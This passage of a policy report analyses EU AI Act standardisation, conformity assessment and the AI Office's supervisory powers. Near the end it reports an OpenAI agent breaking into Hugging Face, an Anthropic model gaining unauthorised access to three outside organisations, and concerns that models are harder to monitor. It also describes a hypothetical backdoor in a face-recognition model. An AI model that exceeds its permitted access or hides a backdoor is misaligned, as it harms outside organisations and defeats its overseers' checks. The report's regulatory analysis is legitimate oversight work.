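2. The experts in JTC 21 write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and comment on legal points, but they have no vote.
3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft.
4. JTC 21 works through the comments. The national bodies normally vote a second time, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
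5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Only the last stage has a legal effect, known as the presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that a provider who follows a cited standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities.

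If there were a cited standard on accuracy and the provider of the CV-screening tool had followed it, an inspector who thought the tool rejected too many suitable applicants would have to prove that it broke the law, for instance by testing it. Without such a standard, the provider has to explain why 75% recall is an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and the inspector may not be convinced.

Providers don't have to follow a standard, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that follows a standard covering only accuracy still has to show by other means that its system is robust. Each standard must include an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists what the standard leaves out. A clause that only refers the reader to another standard can't count as covering a legal requirement.

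### What the Commission asked for

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It replaced one from May 2023 and covers ten subjects, all for high-risk systems. Three of the subjects are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which Article 15 covers.

The standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" for judging compliance, but only "where applicable". They must also reflect the state of the art, meaning consolidated good practice. The specifications may be based on technology, process or method, so a standard can meet the request by describing how to choose a threshold without setting one.

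The request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards only if these are compatible with the Act. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known standard on AI management systems, was not compatible because its basic concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differ from the Act's. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting it as a European standard anyway, but a certificate under it would not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

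### Missed deadlines and a failed vote

The first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. It adopted the new request only ten weeks before that date, and CEN and CENELEC missed the second deadline too.

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found fault with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and the way they fitted together.

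In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work. One of the measures lets them publish a standard without a second vote if the public enquiry goes well, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The confederation (ETUC) leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness.

The first enquiry to finish, on the draft quality management standard prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), closed in January 2026. ETUC reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments and failed both voting criteria, which are the number of national members in favour and the share of the population they represent. JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with disputed answers to the comments.

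By July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published the revised text as EN 18286:2026. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

In February 2026, JTC 21 had a joint draft on accuracy and robustness that was almost ready to go to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authority, no longer included the draft among the committee's major projects. CEN/CENELEC started a new project on accuracy alone on 4 August, and robustness became a separate project the same month.

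The table shows where the ten subjects stand. Where it gives no date for a draft, the status is from the July list.

| Subject | Main standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Drafts; the one on bias appeared in English in November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Information for users | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
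| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | New project since August 2026; separate drafts exist for computer vision and language |
| Robustness | Separate project | New project since August 2026; no draft yet |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; German comment period ended in July 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published, and cited in October 2026 |
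| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The two subjects without a general draft are the ones for which Article 15 most obviously needs numbers.

### What happens in February 2027

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the new accuracy project began. Under EU law, a standard counts as harmonised only if a standards body adopted it on the basis of a Commission request. The Commission will therefore almost certainly have to extend the request or issue a new one, as it did in 2025. The expiry should not affect EN 18286, which the Commission has already cited.

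The more important date is 2 December 2027, when the requirements start to apply to hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. If the enquiry on another draft closed at the end of February 2027 and the remaining steps took as long, the citation would come in mid-November, about two weeks before providers needed it. A draft that passes its enquiry could move faster, since it can skip the second vote, but a standard on accuracy is further from completion.

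Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to write "common specifications" itself, which give providers the same presumption. One of the conditions is that the standards bodies have not delivered on time. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to do this but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. It also said that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help providers understand what the Commission expects, but it would not shift the burden of proof.

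### Is there enough settled science?

Even if every standard is finished on time, it can record only what experts agree on. For systems that sort cases into two classes, they agree on a good deal, including how to calculate recall and confidence intervals. A standard that required every provider to report both would be a real improvement.

Much less is settled for language models. Davenport's question of how many test texts are enough is still open, and the definitions that Bean and colleagues reviewed were often contested. Since the state of the art excludes experimental methods, a standard can give the least guidance on the newest systems. The provider of a CV-screening tool built on a language model could follow an accuracy standard in full and still have to devise the most important test itself.

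Disagreement has also slowed the drafting. The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in an early brief that members had often found it hard to agree on which new standards the Act required and what they should cover.

Some parts of a standard also go out of date much faster than others. A standard that named a particular benchmark for language models could easily be out of date when it appeared, while the formula for a confidence interval would still be correct. More than three years passed between the Commission's first request and the restart of the accuracy project, and in less than half that time the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from almost unsolved to saturated.

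### Can one standard set levels for every use?

The ten subjects are horizontal, meaning that the same accuracy standard has to cover a hiring tool, a motorway camera and a system that marks exams. No single number could suit all three. According to the request, standards can't always consider each intended purpose, but they must at least offer a range of technical solutions from which a provider can choose.

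The request allows for numbers in narrower fields. Where justified, the standards should set out metrics for measuring accuracy "against suitably defined levels" in particular kinds of system. The request also mentions possible specifications for biometrics, the first area in Annex III.

Biometrics is a good candidate because the task is narrow and the right answer is known. Suppose a standard required that a gate comparing travellers' faces with their passports wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000. If the gate makes no such mistake in n independent comparisons, the provider can be 95% confident that it meets the limit when

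(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≤ 0.05

which takes about 30,000 comparisons. An inspector could check every part of that claim. Choosing one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000 would still be a decision about how much risk to accept, but the standard would make it once, in public, for every provider.

A similar standard for hiring tools would be much harder to write. Recruiters disagree about who is suitable, and the harm from a wrong rejection depends on the job and on how many other employers use the same tool. A standard could still specify how many recruiters must judge each test application and how to report their disagreement.

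### Good procedures and a bad product

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. A provider that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity for those procedures, but not for the accuracy of its products.

Suppose a provider decides that its CV-screening tool needs a recall of only 55% and writes down a reason. It then measures 60% on a proper sample, has the responsible manager sign the report, and reviews the figure every year. Its procedures may be in order at every step, yet the tool rejects four in ten suitable applicants.

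"Objectively verifiable" criteria don't ensure that a provider's pass mark is high enough, because an inspector can verify that the provider has set a mark and recorded a reason for it without showing that the mark is adequate. The Commission reviews draft standards against a checklist under which requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A standard on quality management doesn't fit this checklist well, because Article 17 itself regulates how the company works.

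Procedures still have value. A company that must plan its tests, keep the results and investigate complaints is more likely to discover that its tool fails older applicants than one that tests without a plan. Procedures also produce the records that inspectors need. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, give standards an important role in encouraging best practices. But a sound process doesn't guarantee a good result, and how much it improves the odds depends on the performance levels that the provider sets for itself.

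The Ada Lovelace Institute describes JTC 21's standards as focused on procedure and documentation, and suggests that the Commission use common specifications for questions of safety and fundamental rights that the standards don't address. A public authority would then decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission would face the same technical difficulties as JTC 21, but it would be politically accountable for the figure it chose.

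### Who writes the standards

If a standard contains judgements about acceptable risk, it matters who makes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

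The Commission replied that it doesn't hold official figures on who takes part. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission pointed instead to a spring 2025 survey by JTC 21, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

That survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and they may not have been representative. If just over half of the 146 came from those groups, their share of all 195 could be from 38% to 63%, depending on who the other 49 were. "Independents" may include consultants with industrial clients, which is what the campaign group wanted to find out. A head count also doesn't measure influence, since a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting while a charity may send someone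 to only a few.

The EU tries to reduce this imbalance by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The environmental organisation seems mainly to observe the work.

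The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that companies have the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that sells AI. This is a good reason to allow such experts, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

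In a statement annexed to the reply, CEN and CENELEC cite their internal rules, under which working documents should not leave the participating organisations. Their code of conduct also restricts experts from revealing who else attended. They point out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that for AI they have gone beyond their usual practice by adding a website and a newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers. The failed vote on quality management suggests that the enquiry is more than a formality, but outsiders see a draft only after its drafters have made the main choices.

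Part of the dispute is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires their disclosure. The Commission argues that this requirement applies only once a standard has been cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. On that argument, anyone should now be able to obtain the text of EN 18286. The European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

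The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, was reviewing the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

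Her decision clears the Commission's conduct but doesn't establish that the committee is balanced. Outsiders can't check this because the affiliations are unpublished.

### China's numerical pass marks

China shows that a standard can contain numbers. Its basic security requirements for generative AI services appeared as a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024 and became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Companies use them for the safety assessment that they submit when they register a public chatbot. The 2024 document set these figures:

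| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The provider draws the risky questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which must cover 31 listed risks, including inciting the subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The tests in the last two rows complement each other, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the third test but fail the fourth. Similarly, a benefits system that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity and no specificity.

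With these figures, two inspectors with the same results will reach the same verdict, which Article 15 can't ensure. But the provider writes its own question bank, and a model that scores 90% on easy questions may score less than 80% on hard ones. Luck can also affect the result, since a model that gives acceptable answers to 89% of the questions in the long run would still reach 90% on 1,000 random questions about one time in six.

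The figures also don't show whether the property is worth measuring. Many of the listed risks concern political content that the Chinese government wants to suppress, and a model can score well by censoring thoroughly. The EU could copy the form of the Chinese standard without its content, for example by requiring a minimum sample and a rule for harmless cases. A single set of pass marks would be harder to copy, because the Chinese standard covers one kind of product and mostly one kind of failure, while the EU's list of high-risk uses runs from exams to border control.

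### Why general-purpose models have a code instead

The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's request does not cover these models. The Commission first wrote the request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal and its rules on general-purpose models were not final. In the 2025 version, it updated the legal references and the deadline but deliberately kept the same scope.

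A standard also could not have been ready by August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, a year after the Act entered into force. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice, which can be written faster. Independent experts drafted the current Code in about ten months, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society.

Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties. A provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show by other adequate means that it complies. But the Code can't confer the presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards.

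The AI Office might doubt that a provider tried hard enough in testing to bring out its model's hacking ability. If the provider had followed a cited standard, the Office would have to prove that the testing fell short of the law. No such standard exists, and a provider that has followed the Code can cite it as evidence, but the Office doesn't have to presume that the testing was sufficient. The practical difference may be modest, because the Commission has endorsed the Code and would find it awkward to punish a company for following it. The difference is greatest where the Code uses words such as "appropriate", since a provider can follow the Code in good faith and still disagree with the Office about what it requires.

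The weaker status has an advantage for now, because methods for testing the most advanced models change within months, and a presumption based on last year's method would protect providers whose tests no longer detect many problems.

### The duty to encourage benchmarks

Article 15(2) offers another route to better measurement. It requires the Commission to work with organisations such as metrology institutes, the public bodies that maintain units like the kilogram, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. The Commission must only "encourage" this work "as appropriate", and the article sets no deadline. A resulting benchmark would give a provider the presumption of conformity only if a harmonised standard or a common specification adopted it.

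The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a European benchmarking institute to take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. Such an institute could show how a product compares with others on the market, which standards on procedure do not. For example, it could keep a secret collection of job applications, have several recruiters judge each one, and test every hiring tool on the market on them. If most established tools found 85% of the suitable applicants, a provider whose tool found 60% would have to explain the gap. Someone would still have to use that comparison to decide how far below 85% a lawful tool may fall.

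## Conformity assessment and checking by regulators

The standards leave most pass marks to the provider, so it matters a great deal who checks the results. For most high-risk systems, the provider checks them itself. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure to show before sale that a system meets the legal requirements. In the Annex VI version, called internal control, the provider checks its own work. The Annex VII version adds a check by a notified body, an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated for the task.

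### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, assigns a procedure to each type of system.

| System | Procedure | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
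| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | A notified body, or a public authority for police, immigration and asylum systems |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, plus the AI requirements and parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |

Nobody can use the second row yet because the only harmonised standard covers quality management. A company that sells face recognition therefore has no standard to apply for accuracy or robustness and would have to go to a notified body. The provider of a hiring tool does not need a notified body, whether or not standards exist. The Commission can extend Annex VII to other Annex III uses, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

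For AI in products, the Act relies on older product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names, criticise this reliance in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and that law was usually written to address other dangers. A product that its law treats as fairly harmless can therefore avoid the AI requirements even if the AI makes it more dangerous.

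The procedures can also fit AI badly. Most product laws draw on eight standard modules, some of which check whether mass-produced items match an approved sample. These checks can catch a badly made lift part, but they are little use for a program, because its copies are identical and its faults are in the design. Cars and other vehicles currently have no conformity procedure for the AI Act's requirements.

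### What an assessor may ask for

Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. No outsider sees the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the documentation. It can go further in steps:

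1. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant, but only as far as its task requires.
2. It can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own.
3. It can examine the trained model, including the parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

This order works well for accuracy. An assessor who doubts the stated error rate of a face-recognition gate can test the gate on new photographs without seeing the model's parameters. It works less well for hidden flaws, such as a backdoor that makes the model accept any face next to a certain symbol. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor, and the assessor might have no grounds for a reasoned request.

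A certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in products. The notified body carries out periodic audits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

### A hiring tool from test to reassessment

Suppose the CV-screening tool has the test record described earlier, with overall recall of 80% against a pass mark of 75%, but only 50% among the few applicants over 50. A careful outside assessor would probably ask for a larger sample. Under internal control, the provider's own manager decides, and in this example approves the tool.

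The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark that users reach through the interface. If a notified body had taken part, its number would follow the mark, so the missing number shows customers that nobody outside the company was involved. The provider registers itself and the tool in an EU database and can then start selling. None of these steps produces new evidence about the tool.

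After the sale, the provider must collect and review experience from the system's use. This is hard for a hiring tool because its worst mistakes are rejections of good applicants, whom nobody looks at again. Suppose the provider persuades 40 customers to each have two recruiters read 100 random applications in full, including ones the tool rejected. Of the 4,000 applications, 400 turn out to be suitable.

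| | Suitable applicants | Invited by the tool | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 36–64% |
| Everyone else | 350 | 251 | 72% | 67–76% |
| All | 400 | 276 | 69% | 64–74% |

The whole interval for all applicants is now below the pass mark, and the gap between the age groups is too large to attribute to chance. The provider has to correct the tool, withdraw it or disable it. If the gap amounts to unlawful age discrimination, the provider must also report it as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition of that term includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

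At ten minutes per reading, this sample takes about 1,300 hours of recruiters' time. A provider that only counted customer complaints would have needed far less time but found nothing. The Commission's planned guidelines include sets on monitoring after sale and on substantial modification, according to IPEX, the EU's platform for exchange between parliaments.

The provider wants to replace the language model inside the tool. This requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the language model most likely counts, since it can change both accuracy and bias. Correcting a spelling mistake in the menu doesn't count, but selling the tool to choose people for promotion does if the first assessment covered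 only hiring.

The words "foreseen or planned" leave some room for evasion. A provider could write in its first file that it will replace the language model whenever a better one appears, then argue that every replacement was planned. The rule for systems that keep learning suggests a stricter reading, because it exempts only changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance and documented. On that reading, the plan would have to specify a test for the new version, such as 75% recall both overall and among the over-50s.

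In the new assessment of this tool, the same company repeats its three checks and signs again. National market surveillance authorities can still demand the documentation, the datasets and, in some cases, the source code, but they have no obligation to inspect any particular tool.

### A shortage of assessors

A member state's notifying authority designates a notified body after checking its expertise, security and independence. The Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the body has no accreditation certificate. The body may not advise providers on the systems it assesses or have a stake in them.

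These designations have hardly begun. The EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, include delays in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation of its members under the AI Act might not start until early 2027, because further EU and national rules had to come first.

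That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess every AI medical device before August 2028. There is less time for biometric systems, whose rules apply from December 2027. *Euro Roundup* had already reported in October 2025 that the association feared a shortage could "massively hinder" regulation (Taylor, 2025). The association's members earn money from assessments, so they benefit from quick designation, but the EU's own account of the delays supports their concern.

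The amended Act eases the problem for products by letting notified bodies already designated under product laws assess compliance with the AI requirements too, provided their independence and AI expertise have been checked. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. The change helps with medical devices but not with face recognition, which has no such bodies.

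Assessors also need a common method, which the draft European standard prEN 18285 is meant to supply. The Commission asked for procedures that cover both internal control and outside assessment, and for criteria for judging assessors' competence. These criteria would matter most for internal control, where a provider could otherwise give the task to anyone on its staff.

Regulatory sandboxes could show how well the procedures work. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, so the authority can see how long an assessment takes and which evidence is missing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that representatives of member states shared their experience of sandboxes in Brussels on 18 November 2026. Sandbox results will need to be interpreted with some caution, because companies with something to hide are unlikely to apply.

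### The experience with medical devices

Outside assessment of medical devices is well established. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies designated under the EU's two 2017 regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests. Building enough capacity to assess devices under these regulations took years. In 2023 the EU had to give many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, largely because the notified bodies couldn't assess them all in time.

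Outside assessors can also miss violations. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. The fraud became public in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The newer medical device regulation requires unannounced audits.

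An assessor could have discovered the fraud by cutting open an implant. The equivalent for AI is running the product on data the provider didn't choose. Annex VII requires this only if the notified body is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, so a provider with convincing documentation may never face an independent test.

### The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models

General-purpose models need no approval before sale. The provider of a model with systemic risk notifies the Commission and, if it follows the Code of Practice, also sends its Model Report. It doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the AI Office checks compliance afterwards.

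Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model, order measures and impose fines. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out two situations in which the Office can evaluate a model: when the information the provider has supplied is insufficient to judge compliance, and when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

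The panel is a group of experts who advise the Office. It can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the upper tier. The Office may then act but doesn't have to. Under the panel's rules, on EUR-Lex, members must be independent of AI providers and should be paid for tasks the Office gives them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, according to Uuk.

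*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that run it, up to everything the provider's own employees can access. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. On paper, these powers are much stronger than those of a notified body, which can examine a model only as a last resort.

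The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could learn which dangers the Office suspects, or train its next model on the test questions. But the provider may then be unable to check a result it disputes, unless the Commission discloses the evidence later in the proceedings.

In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total.

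Legal access is of little use without people who can run the tests. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. If the Code's safety chapter applies to 15 providers, the upper end of its drafters' estimate, that is just over two people per provider. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. A strict ban might exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

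### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code also requires providers to use independent outside evaluators in addition to their own tests. A provider is exempt if its new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. It can search, for example, by keeping a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody qualified, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

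Evaluators need technical skill, expertise in the risk and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The provider must give them enough access, information and time, and must not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. After release, the provider must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model and promise not to sue them for testing in good faith.

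These terms are better than what outside testers could count on before, but the provider still chooses the evaluators for the assessment before release, and usually pays them. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften criticism. The exception for providers who search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one could also become routine, because the few qualified organisations can't test every model at once.

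### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to be ready. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions on Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

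More specific requests followed in October about the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk says it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a spokesman had already said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

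In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Article 2(8) exempts research and development before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but nobody had planned a real-world test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models a company never releases.

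The Commission's best argument probably rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This argument is strong if the model was already on the market, but the exemption is much harder to overcome if it was a research model that the company never released, even though the damage to Hugging Face was the same.

### Checking what providers claim

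Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from its provider. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations.

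Regulators can check reported compute against records that are hard to fake, such as electricity bills. Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, and its chips perform 4 × 10^11 operations per joule, as in the earlier energy example. The training should then have used about 6,250 MWh. If the data centre's bills for those weeks show 14,400 MWh, the true figure could be 2.07 × 10^25, about twice the threshold. The mismatch doesn't prove the report false, because the chips may have been doing other work or running inefficiently, but it justifies a request for the logs of individual training jobs.

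To check a provider's test results, the Office has to rerun the tests. If a provider reports that its model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks and the Office gets 15 with the same method, chance could easily explain the difference. A result of 25 would need another explanation, such as weaker elicitation by the provider. An exact rerun would repeat any flaw in the provider's method, so the Office should also test the model on its own tasks.

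The Office already has the authority to carry out both checks, but it may lack staff, computing power and its own collection of secret tasks. The letter's demand is therefore mainly about money and recruitment.

### Self-assessment or outside assessment

The strongest arguments for self-assessment are about expertise and cost. A provider knows its product, has the data and can test it every week. An outside assessor has to learn the system first, and may know less about new kinds of AI than the provider does. Requiring outside assessment of every hiring tool would also lengthen the queue for notified bodies, and the fees and delays would hurt small companies most.

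The main weakness is a lack of independence. The manager who approved the CV-screening tool had a reason not to ask for a larger sample, and no outsider would have noticed. Notified bodies don't fully solve this problem, because the provider chooses and pays them. The Act makes it harder for providers to shop around for approval by requiring each body to inform the others when it refuses or withdraws one.

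Outside assessment threatens companies' secrets less than they often suggest. Notified bodies and the Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential, as auditors do. The strictest precautions make sense for a model's weights, which a thief could copy and use, but an assessor can test a hiring tool without taking anything away. Secrecy can also be a reason for outside assessment, because only an outsider can test a product on questions the provider has never seen.

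The Act's division between the two procedures doesn't follow these considerations closely. It requires outside assessment of a face-recognition gate at an office as long as standards are missing, even though people can easily see when a faulty gate turns someone away. For hiring software it relies on internal control, although rejected applicants rarely learn that the software made a mistake.

Random inspections would be a cheaper remedy than having a notified body assess every tool. Suppose the monitoring sample described above costs €80,000, and a provider that skips it risks a fine of €1 million if an authority inspects. If authorities inspect one provider in 50 each year, the expected fine is €20,000, so a provider saves money by skipping the sample. If they inspect one in ten, the expected fine rises to €100,000, which is more than the sample costs. Inspectors could test tools on a secret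 set of applications like the one suggested for a benchmarking institute, and providers that had done their own checks properly would run little risk of a fine.
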